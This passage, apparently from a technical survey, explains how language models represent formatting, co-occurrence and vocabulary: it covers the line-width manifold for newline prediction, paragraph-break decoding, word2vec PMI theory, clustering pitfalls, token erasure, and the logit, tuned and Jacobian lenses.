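A grid that passes all these checks still doesn't show that the model uses the pattern. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed one formatting pattern through to the model's output. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts newlines in text wrapped at a fixed width, such as email archives and judicial rulings.

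To predict a line break, the model has to work out how long the current line is, how wide the text is, and whether the next word fits, because tokens don't come with character counts. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the last line has reached 42, ending in "also called". The word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so if that is the next word, the correct prediction is a newline.

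Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to newlines in the right places. The researchers then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all positions with the same number of characters since the last newline, which gave 150 vectors, one per count. Each vector is an average over many different tokens, so similarities between vectors are unlikely to come from identical tokens.

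The 150 vectors lie on a curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. In the first three dimensions the curve resembles a helix. A straight line would work poorly because layer normalisation limits vector length, leaving little room to separate 150 counts along one direction.

A similarity map of the 150 vectors has a broad bright band along the diagonal because the vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. Further from the diagonal, the cosines become negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and attribute it to fitting many vectors into few dimensions.

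A simplified version of their explanation places the vectors around a circle. Give the point at angle θ five coordinates: 1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ and √2 sin 2θ. Two points separated by an angle δ then have a cosine similarity of

(1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5.

| Separation δ | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

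Points on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of 0.20 only because five dimensions can't keep all the points apart. These similarities appear on a map as faint stripes parallel to the diagonal, which a reader could mistake for a repeating format.

### From the curve to the newline

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that use this curve to compare the current character count with the line width, which the model represents at the newlines. The query and key matrices of such a head rotate the count and width curves relative to each other, so that a count matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the line is almost full. A single head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them.

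In the model's late layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real data, such a boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Several interventions tested whether the model relies on this geometry:

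- Setting the main directions of the curve to 0 in one early layer greatly increased the prediction loss only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, the researchers also removed random directions.
- In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline.
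- Similar changes to the directions for characters remaining also affected the newline prediction.

The explanation also suggested that inserting certain strings could disrupt the newline prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it acts as a delimiter. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line length, the heads attended partly to it and the newline prediction broke down. They tried 180 two-character strings in total. Most reduced the newline's probability only moderately from 0.79, but a few, mostly related to code, reduced it a lot. The strings that the heads attended to more tended to reduce it more.

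Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a similarity map could provide. They identify the quantity underlying the pattern and the attention heads that read it. They also show that changing the pattern changes the output it is supposed to control while leaving other predictions mostly intact.

The researchers also didn't find the mechanism through the map. They started with patching and with probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from activations, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they hadn't expected the model to represent the line width only at newlines. Their first clues came from learned features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Probes can also mislead. A linear probe recovered the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), although the model doesn't represent the count along a straight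 line.

T-Tech looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted newlines correctly 12% to 20% of the time, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m and 71% to 78% for Gemma 2 models. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more than size, because Pythia-410m did better than the larger GPT-2 XL, which reached 20%. In the stronger models, three dimensions explained at least 94% of the variance between counts.

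This reproduction is less conclusive than the original because it involves no interventions. It also uses only one line width, so the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to about 150, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Chaudhari (*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*) found that in a small transformer trained on line breaking, the curve emerged at about the same time as accurate line breaks. This is consistent with the model using the curve, but timing alone can't establish that it does.

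### Tables, brackets and indentation

In a markdown table, the same "|" token separates all the cells, so a map should show a regular grid. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku that respond to this token only in particular rows or columns. In larger tables, vectors for the row and column numbers showed the same ringing as the character counts. So identical tokens can carry different information about their position in a format, but the researchers didn't test whether Haiku uses that information.

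*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studies similar patterns in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. It includes a similarity map of the average activations for each bracket depth at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B. In the map, depth 0 has a direction of its own, and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. Bassi and Tomar take this as confirmation of a one-dimensional curve with an outlier. But if one average is far from the others and the rest almost coincide, a single direction will explain most of the variance whether or not the model counts brackets.

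Bassi and Tomar's bracket probes were at least 99% accurate on training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data, where guessing would give 9%. They suspect that the probes relied on which bracket tokens tended to occur at each depth. Their probes for indentation and table columns were about 94% accurate or better on new data.

They also replaced the three main directions for each quantity with those from a token with a different value. This reduced probe accuracy at least 28 times as much as replacing random directions did. So the information is concentrated in those directions, but, as they acknowledge, this doesn't show that the model's output depends on them. Gurnee and colleagues measured that dependence directly by checking the newline predictions.

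*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses small models trained on bracket strings to compare the information a probe can read from a model's activations with the information the model uses. Bracket strings suit this test because the correct depth and the last unclosed bracket are known at every position.

### What a paragraph break contains

Two paragraph breaks in the same text may form a very bright cell in a similarity map, yet their activations can contain different information about what comes next. The earlier patching experiments showed that when a double newline's activations are copied into a blank prompt, the model often writes about the next paragraph's topic. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues compared this patching method with a trained one, using Llama 3.2 3B.

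Researchers trained a linear map on 100,000 examples to turn the activations at a paragraph break into a SONAR vector for the next paragraph. SONAR is a separate model that converts text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and back. The map's input was the attention and feed-forward outputs of the last 12 layers, with each coordinate standardised.

They again compared the decoded and original paragraphs by cosine similarity. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the two paragraphs had at least related subjects and whether they shared details with some supporting facts.

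| Source of the new paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject | Shared details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied activations | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Model with the whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The linear map reached a similarity of 0.55, slightly above the model's 0.50 when the prompt revealed five tokens of the paragraph. With five tokens, the model's text shared details with the original in 17% of cases, and with ten it had a related subject in 51%. With a blank prompt, it matched the subject only 4% of the time. Converting the original paragraph to a SONAR vector and back scored 0.94, so SONAR itself accounts for little of the linear map's error.

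The linear map recovered the subject more often, but copied activations kept more details when they worked. For an original paragraph about identifying migraine triggers, the linear map produced repetitive sentences about migraine symptoms, while the copied activations led to a fluent paragraph about sleep.

The 76% is hard to interpret as evidence of planning, because consecutive paragraphs usually have related subjects and the linear map could learn to predict the next subject from the current one. A baseline that predicts the next paragraph from the previous one would show how much the activations add. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a decoder can infer a plan that the model doesn't contain.

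Information about the rest of the document was much harder to recover. A similar linear map predicted an outline of the whole answer from the newline after the user's request. The outline's subject matched the original's at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the original.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested whether the double newline itself brings in information about the next paragraph. In texts on 20 pairs of topics, they replaced tokens near the real break with double newlines and decoded the activations there. The similarity to the second paragraph was 0.62 at the real break, 0.45 with a double newline five tokens early, and 0.31 with one five tokens late. Ordinary tokens before the break averaged 0.12, so an early double newline seems to bring some of the information forward. The effect varied considerably between tokens.

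## Why co-occurring tokens form clusters

People often explain a cluster of similar vectors by saying that its tokens co-occur, which can mean either that they appear in the same contexts or that they appear next to each other. "Monday" and "Tuesday" both appear between "on" and "morning", but seldom side by side. "New" and "York" often appear side by side, but neither could replace the other in a sentence. Training gives interchangeable tokens similar embeddings. Adjacent tokens become related mostly in the hidden activations, because attention passes information between their positions.

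### A small co-occurrence table

An example corpus contains 23 phrases: "on Monday morning" six times, "on Monday" twice, "on Tuesday morning" five times and "in New York City" ten times. Each cell below shows how often the column's word comes directly before or after the row's word.

| | on | morning | in | New | York | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tuesday** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
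| **New** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **York** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rows for "Monday" and "Tuesday" have a cosine of 70/(10 × 7.07), or 0.99, although the two words are never adjacent. "New" and "York" are adjacent ten times, and their rows have a cosine of 0.

The result depends on the size of the counting window. If the window includes words two places away, "New" and "York" both gain "in" and "City" as shared neighbours, and their cosine rises to 0.67, while the cosine for the two days stays at 0.99. A wider window therefore makes the two relations harder to tell apart.

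### What word2vec learns

The best-understood case is word2vec, a method for training word vectors that predates transformers. It gives every word two vectors, w for its role as a word and c for its role as a context. For each word-context pair found in the text, training raises the dot product w·c and lowers the word's dot products with k randomly drawn contexts. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) derives the values these dot products should reach by the end of training.

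Write x for w·c, #(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the totals of each word, and N for the number of pairs in the corpus. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the part of the objective that depends on x is

#(w,c) log σ(x) + k (#(w) #(c) / N) log σ(−x).

Its derivative is zero when σ(x)/σ(−x) = #(w,c) N / (k #(w) #(c)). The left side equals e^x, so

w·c = log(#(w,c) N / (#(w) #(c))) − log k.

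The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the pair occurs and how often it would occur if the words were independent. The small corpus has 108 adjacent pairs, counting each in both directions. "New" and "York" each appear as the first word in 20 of them, and the pair appears 10 times, so the ratio is 10 × 108/(20 × 20) = 2.7 and the PMI is 0.99.

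Adjacency thus determines the product of one word's w and another word's c, but it does not directly determine how similar their w vectors are. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" had the same PMI with every context, and the context vectors spanned the whole space, their word vectors would be identical. For words whose contexts are similar but not identical, Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that the dot product of their word vectors is high.

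The formula also assumes enough dimensions for every dot product to vary independently. On Wikipedia text with k = 5, word2vec's objective ended 7% away from its optimum with 1,000 dimensions and 39% away with 100.

Likewise, in a language model the embedding of "Barack" can favour "Obama" as the next token without resembling the embedding of "Obama".

### Months that never meet

Months share contexts, but in a wide window they also occur together, as in "between March and May". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) separated shared context from direct co-occurrence experimentally in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They built word vectors from a matrix of values close to the PMI for 25,000 words in Wikipedia, using a window of 16 words on each side. The matrix value for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They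 proved that this symmetry places the months around a circle, with smaller ripples in further dimensions.

They then set every month–month value to what it would be if the months were independent, and left the rest of the matrix alone. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still formed a circle with the months in the right order. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Two words can therefore be similar without co-occurring directly, provided enough other words distinguish their contexts.

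The same approach explains clusters within clusters. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. On average, the co-occurrence value falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in the tree. For a small tree of organisms, the theory predicts that one of the strongest directions separates plants from animals, and that weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both matched such predictions much better than shuffled words did.

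### From word pairs to next-token prediction

These proofs cover models that learn only from pairs of words. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so the table needs a column for every distinct context. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use such a table, with a 1 wherever a token follows a context in the training data and a 0 elsewhere. They argue that the trained token and context vectors factorise the centred table, and that the model learns the strongest patterns in that table first.

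The analysis assumes that the model's layers put no limits on each context vector and that there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the result is an idealisation.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, gives a bound that doesn't need so many dimensions. Let D be the squared distance between two tokens' vectors, and H the Hellinger distance between the distributions of contexts in which they appear (0 if these are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). With ε for the model's average prediction error, p for the frequency of the rarer token, and positive constants a and b,

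√(1 − e^(−aD)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−bD)) + √(ε/p).

If ε/p is small, tokens with nearby vectors must have similar contexts, and vice versa. If ε is 0.0001, the error term is 0.1 for a token that makes up 1% of the text and 3.2 for one that makes up 0.001%. H can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about the rarer token. Clusters of rare tokens are therefore less trustworthy, especially when the tokens hardly occur in training. Wang checked the theory only in a simulation, where distances between 16 groups of tokens had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

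Both analyses concern the vectors a model uses to score the next token. If the model has separate input and output matrices, these are the unembedding vectors, so neither result necessarily holds for the token embeddings.

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) raises a more basic problem with explanations based on shared next tokens. They need contexts that recur, but nearly every long context in a training set is unique and has exactly one next token. For balanced data of this kind, existing theory predicts that training ends with the vectors for different next tokens equally far apart, regardless of what the tokens mean.

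In one experiment, small transformers were trained on 800 inputs, each containing a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle", and the labels gave no indication that "red circle" and "red square" were related. After 30 passes through the data, a similarity map of the last layer still showed higher similarity between inputs that shared a colour or shape. After 10,000 passes, the largest model had moved towards the predicted arrangement, with high similarity only between inputs that had the same label.

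Similar inputs can therefore get similar vectors even if different tokens follow them, at least for a while. A large language model that sees most of its text only a few times may never approach the final stage, but these experiments are too small to show whether that happens.

### Three statistics in a transformer

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed attention itself. They showed that, early in training, the weights of a transformer without feed-forward blocks are approximately combinations of three tables of corpus statistics. Here are some strongly related words that they picked out from a collection of children's stories:

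| Relation | Word | Related words |
|---|---|---|
| Often comes directly after it | "red" | "ball", "car", "truck" |
| Often follows the same words | "happy" | "sad", "excited", "scared" |
| Often comes earlier in the same text | "fish" | "pond", "lake", "boat" |

The middle row describes the relation between "Monday" and "Tuesday". It also shows that a cluster isn't a list of synonyms, because "happy" and "sad" have opposite meanings but fit into the same sentences. The last row adds a relation that the small corpus couldn't show, between words that appear in the same text without being adjacent or interchangeable.

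In the theory, the output matrix starts as the table of direct followers, while the attention scores combine the other two tables. For a three-layer model with a 3,000-word vocabulary, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs at a low learning rate. At ten times that rate, it was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

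Im and colleagues also compared their predictions with Pythia-1.4B, which does have feed-forward blocks. Early in training, the similarities between its tokens closely matched the theory, but they later diverged from it, starting in the lower layers. Corpus statistics therefore seem to be a good explanation of how the clusters first form, but a weaker one of what a fully trained model contains.

### Clusters that the method creates

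Nobody can inspect 50,000 vectors by eye, so researchers use algorithms to find clusters. Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle are a useful test of these algorithms, because no gap is wider than the others and so the months have no natural groups.

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. With k = 4, it might group the months as December to February, March to May and so on. This looks as if the algorithm has discovered the four seasons, but the user chose the number four, and other starting centres might produce January to March, April to June and so on, which fits equally well.

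A nearest-neighbour graph links each vector to its n closest neighbours, and each connected group is a cluster. With n = 2, the vectors for the months form a single ring. January and July are in the same cluster even though their vectors point in opposite directions, because a chain of similar months connects them. The graph also gives every vector n neighbours, even one that resembles no other vector.

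A two-dimensional projection has to discard most of the data. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions with the most variance. If it drops the third coordinate, (3, 0, 2) and (3, 0, −2) are plotted at the same point, although their cosine similarity is only 0.38. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep close neighbours together instead. The distances between groups in these plots mean little, and with some settings t-SNE arranges random points in clumps.

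A projection can also show a real pattern unrelated to meaning. When Karkada and colleagues analysed Gemma 2 2B's activations for the names of US states, the strongest component distinguished names with two tokens, such as "New York". They left that component out of their plots.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis group words by whether their values are positive or negative on a few of the strongest directions. In a small dataset of organisms, the sign on one direction separated out the animals, a second narrowed them to mammals, and a third narrowed those to cats. However, three directions can produce up to eight groups in any data, and the sign is nearly arbitrary for a word whose value is close to 0.

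Running the same method on random vectors or shuffled labels shows how much structure the method produces by itself. Changing k or n also helps, as does checking the cosine similarities between a cluster's members in the full space.

### Local geometry of real vocabularies

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) studied the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and included random baselines. For each token, they took the 1,200 nearest embeddings and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of their variance. They call this count the token's intrinsic dimension and report that tokens with a lower count have more coherent neighbours.

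| Vector in GPT-2 medium | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| "56" | 508 | "57", "58", "54" |
| "police" | 577 | "cops", "Officers", "NYPD" |
| "Nissan" | 599 | "Mazda", "Hyundai", "Toyota" |
| Random vector | 605 ± 7.3 | "ranch", "aval", "neighb" |
| "Pharma" | 613 | "Pharmaceutical", "Drug", "Doctors" |
| "oit" | 635 | "Ire", "mathemat", "yip" |

The extremes of the table fit that description, but the middle doesn't. "Nissan" has an excellent list of neighbours, yet its count is within the range for random vectors, while the count for "Pharma" is above that range. The measure uses 1,200 neighbours, so a tight cluster of a few dozen car makers may hardly affect it. Lee and colleagues also judged coherence by eye.

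The counts are well below GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions, which they take as a sign that the embeddings lie near a lower-dimensional surface. But points from a Gaussian cloud, which has no such surface, gave a count of 611, so only tokens with counts clearly below the baselines support the claim.

The comparison between models is more convincing. Lee and colleagues computed the cosines between the same 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated the results across models. Most models within a family agreed closely despite differing in size, but the Gemma 2 models agreed much less. In the Llama 3 models with separate input and output matrices, the unembedding vectors agreed with those of other models, but the token embeddings didn't. This is what one would expect if the distributional theories apply to the vectors that score the next token.

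### Semantic axes

Because opposites appear in similar contexts, a nearest-neighbour list may contain both "kind" and "cruel". The difference between their vectors is still informative. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) averaged such differences over ten antonym pairs per scale to get an axis for each of 28 scales in three Gemma 3 models. They then measured the cosine between each axis and the embeddings of 301 words.

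The results correlated with people's ratings of the same words at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The axes also overlap a great deal. Three principal components kept 40% to 55% of the variance across all 28 scales, much as three factors summarise people's ratings. Whitening, the operation behind Park and colleagues' causal inner product, lowered the average correlation with the ratings by about 20%. Whitening may remove real associations between scales along with distortions.

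Kozlowski and colleagues also changed the embeddings and recorded the model's output. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to describe winter as kind. Across the scales, these side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two axes. This is direct evidence that the overlap affects what the model writes.

### Hidden-state neighbours and word associations

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether the clusters persist in hidden activations. It compared the activations of eight instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to the word associations those models gave. The study used 5,000 common English nouns and ran more than 17.5 million trials across two tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16, and in the free-association task,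 it produced five words of its own. Two cues counted as similar if they led to similar responses.

After subtracting the average activation, the researchers computed the cosine between every pair of nouns at each layer. The table shows how these cosines correlate with other measures of similarity, averaged over layers and models. It also shows the share of a noun's five nearest neighbours that are the same under the cosine and the other measure.

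| Compared with | Correlation | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the other seven models | 0.74 | 51% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 | 15% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% |

Two lists of five would share about 0.1% of their entries by chance, so even a 15% overlap is far from random. But that overlap also means the typical list shares only about one word in five with the model's own associations. The high agreement between models suggests that much of the geometry comes from the language they all learned from.

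Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the low correlation for free association to sparse data, since two cues seldom share responses. The neighbour lists support this explanation, because free association does nearly as well as forced choice for the closest neighbours, where responses are most likely to overlap.

The correlation with forced choice also varied with the text around the noun. It was 0.46 when the noun appeared in the task's instructions, and 0.35 when the researchers averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences. Such an average probably mixes several senses and topics.

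### Pieces of one word or name

Adjacent tokens such as " Star" and " Wars" also become related through attention, which can carry information from " Star" to " Wars" but not back. Only the last token of a name can therefore represent the whole name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens at that last token in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

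Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to identify the current token, the three before it and the one after it from a single activation. After the early layers, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens at most positions, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a name or multi-token word. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east". The researchers suggest that the model replaces such tokens with a representation of the whole word, as if the word had its own entry in an unwritten vocabulary.

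The drop appeared both in short factual prompts and at about 80,000 last tokens in Wikipedia articles. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the model could store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Suppose, for example, that " Star" starts as s + a and " Wars" as s + b, where s is a shared part and all the vectors are perpendicular with length 1. Their cosine is 0.5. If attention copies a to the second position, that position becomes s + a + b and the cosine rises to 0.82. If the model then replaces a and b there with a vector for the film, the cosine falls back to 0.5. The pair's cell on a similarity map would brighten and then fade, even though the model now represents the two tokens as one name. This is a prediction, since Feucht and colleagues didn't measure cosines.

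The fading can be consistent with Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that activations often stay close to their own token, because the probes failed to recover the token mainly at the ends of words and names, which are a minority of positions.

Models don't always discard information about the individual tokens in a group. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and its activation at the last digit still depended heavily on the digits in the year. Karkada and colleagues found that this produced bright diagonal lines in a similarity map of years, since years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 end in the same digits.

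Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the fading to list the token sequences that a model treats as units. They scored every sequence by how much the probes' confidence fell between layers 1 and 9, and lowered the score if the fall concerned tokens outside the sequence. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were words or names with several tokens. For Llama-3-8b, which has a vocabulary four times as large, it produced about 900, of which only 5% were. Many of the others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists" or pieces of code. The method also missed nearly all the multi-token words in the articles, so it gives only examples of what the model may treat as a unit.

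## Looking up an activation in the model's vocabulary

A model's embedding and unembedding matrices can serve as ready-made sets of labelled vectors, with the tokens as labels. Comparing a hidden activation with the vectors in either matrix gives a list of tokens. The meaning of the list depends on which matrix and similarity measure are used.

### The procedure

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes these lookups as one procedure with three steps. Let h be the activation and r_1, r_2, ... the reference vectors, each with a label.

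1. Score every reference vector: s_j = f(h, r_j), where f is a measure of similarity.
2. Keep the k vectors with the highest scores, often five or ten.
3. Return their labels.

The embedding lens scores token embeddings by cosine similarity. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation to h and then takes the dot product with each unembedding vector. With e_j and u_j for token j's embedding and unembedding vectors, the scores are

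embedding lens: s_j = (h · e_j) / (|h| |e_j|)

logit lens: s_j = norm(h) · u_j.

The logit lens applies the last step of the model's calculation, so its scores are logits. At the final layer, they give the model's actual predictions. The cosines from the embedding lens can't be read as logits and only rank the tokens.

### When vector length changes the result

Suppose a model uses the same matrix for input and output, so that both lenses compare an activation with the same vectors. The activation is (1, 2, 2), and the final normalisation is RMSNorm without a gain, which turns it into (0.58, 1.15, 1.15). The vocabulary has two tokens:

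| Token | Vector | Length | Cosine | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (1, 2, 1) | 2.45 | 0.95 | 4.04 |
| " dog" | (4, 4, 2) | 6 | 0.89 | 9.24 |

The embedding lens returns " cat", while the logit lens returns " dog" with a probability of 99.4%. Both are correct. The activation's direction is closer to that of " cat", but the model would predict " dog" because the " dog" vector is longer and so needs less alignment to get a high logit. If the " dog" vector were as short as the " cat" vector, its logit would be only 3.77 and both lenses would return " cat".

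A token with a long unembedding vector also gets very low logits when that vector points away from the activation. Its logits therefore vary more than other tokens' logits, and it reaches the top of the list more often. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a commentary Anthropic requested on its own research, suggests that if English tokens have slightly longer vectors, this could make them look too prominent inside multilingual models.

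### Early and late layers

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show exactly what the logit lens leaves out. If F_m is the update that layer m adds to the residual stream, the model's logits are

norm(h + the sum of F_m over all remaining layers) · u_j.

The logit lens sets the sum of the updates from later layers to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped at the current layer. This approximation tends to be good near the end of the model, where few updates are missing, but in an early layer nearly all of them are missing. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers.

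The embedding lens suits the early layers because the residual stream starts as a token embedding. A high cosine with a token's embedding means the activation resembles what the model would receive if that token were in the text. For ordinary text, a lookup in the first layers mostly returns the token already at that position. The lens is more informative for input vectors that don't come from tokens, such as those computed from an image.

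Neither list fully describes an activation. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may not appear near the top.

If a model has separate input and output matrices, the two lenses can give unrelated lists for the same vector. A token's input and output vectors have little in common in such a model, so applying the logit lens to a token's embedding would not normally return that token. If the model uses one matrix for both, an activation that has hardly changed since the input can return the input token under both lenses. Readers could mistake this for a prediction that the token will be repeated, so they should always compare the list with the input.

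The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, applying it to GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. The blogger expected the layers to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. In the largest GPT-2, however, the input token stopped being the top guess almost immediately. The early guesses were sometimes nonsense and sometimes reasonable but wrong. After "an aut", for instance, the lens returned "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones.

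The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, far higher than chance. The rare word "plasma" stayed especially high, perhaps because the model would need to copy it later. Belrose and colleagues found a different pattern in BLOOM and OPT-125m, where the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers.

The GPT-2 result is compatible with Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that activations stay close to their own token throughout a model, though the two seem to conflict. Dooms and Wilhelm compared each activation with what the same token produces at the same layer, not with the token's embedding. The model can therefore retain the token's identity in a form that doesn't show up in a lookup with either vocabulary matrix.

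### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Belrose and colleagues identify two reasons why the logit lens fails in earlier layers. The updates it leaves out may have an average far from zero, which later layers of the model rely on. Layers also represent information in different directions, so the unembedding matrix can misread an early activation. The tuned lens corrects for both:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b).

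The vector b approximates the average missing update, and the matrix A maps one layer's directions to the final layer's. Each layer has its own A and b, which are trained to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones while the model stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

They also measured each lens's overall bias towards certain tokens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged each token's probability over many texts and found that the logit lens differed from the final layer by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family they tested.

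This accuracy has a drawback, because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from anything that correlates with it. If an activation represents basketball and later layers usually compute related concepts, the tuned lens can learn to return those concepts before the model has computed them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* therefore considers it less suitable for finding out what a vector currently contains. Belrose and colleagues partly answer this concern by showing that removing the directions that most affected the tuned lens also tended to change the model's own output disproportionately.

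A newer correction is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It uses derivatives to estimate how a small change to an activation affects the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. Averaging these derivatives over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J per layer, and the lens is

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)),

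where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The list shows tokens that the activation tends to make more likely, either immediately or later in the text. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results were still mostly unreadable.

The evidence that the J lens improves on the logit lens is mixed. The invited review reports that Anthropic's main claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, but that most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions. Versions limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens. In *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 is far smaller and older than the other two models, so the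 benefit may depend on the model.

### A baseball sentence in GPT-2

McCormick ran "The baseball player hit a home run" through GPT-2 small and looked up almost every vector it produced. In the residual stream, the closest token gradually changed from the input word to a prediction. Most changes came in the middle layers and the last two, and the final layer changed the prediction at more than half of the positions. After "player", the model predicted "who", which is reasonable because it fits the sentence so far. The actual next word, "hit", didn't appear at any layer.

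He also looked up the pattern vectors of attention heads, which determine what kind of later position will attend to a token. Here are some results for "home" in the first layer:

| Head | Closest tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | "pitchers", "baseball", "Cubs" |
| 1 | "home", "homes", "Home" |
| 6 | "mining", "planet", "ship" |
| 8 | "mortgage", "investor", "investors" |
| 9 | Hidden by a filter |
| 11 | The end-of-text marker, "He", "She" |

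GPT-2 can't yet use the context in this layer, and McCormick speculates that different heads produce output suited to different meanings of "home", so that a later word about baseball could match head 0 and one about property could match head 8. He thinks heads 9 and 11 may be producing garbage. His filter hides lists that consist mainly of very common or very rare tokens, which are often the closest matches to a vector. He suspects it sometimes hides meaningful results too.

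A vector with no readable neighbours can still matter to the model's computation. The neighbours of the pattern vector for "baseball" in one later head looked meaningless, yet the attention that "baseball" received from other words seemed sensible. The largest weight in the run, 61.9, belonged to a feed-forward neuron that responded to the end-of-text marker. That neuron's output vector matched only the kind of tokens that the filter removes.

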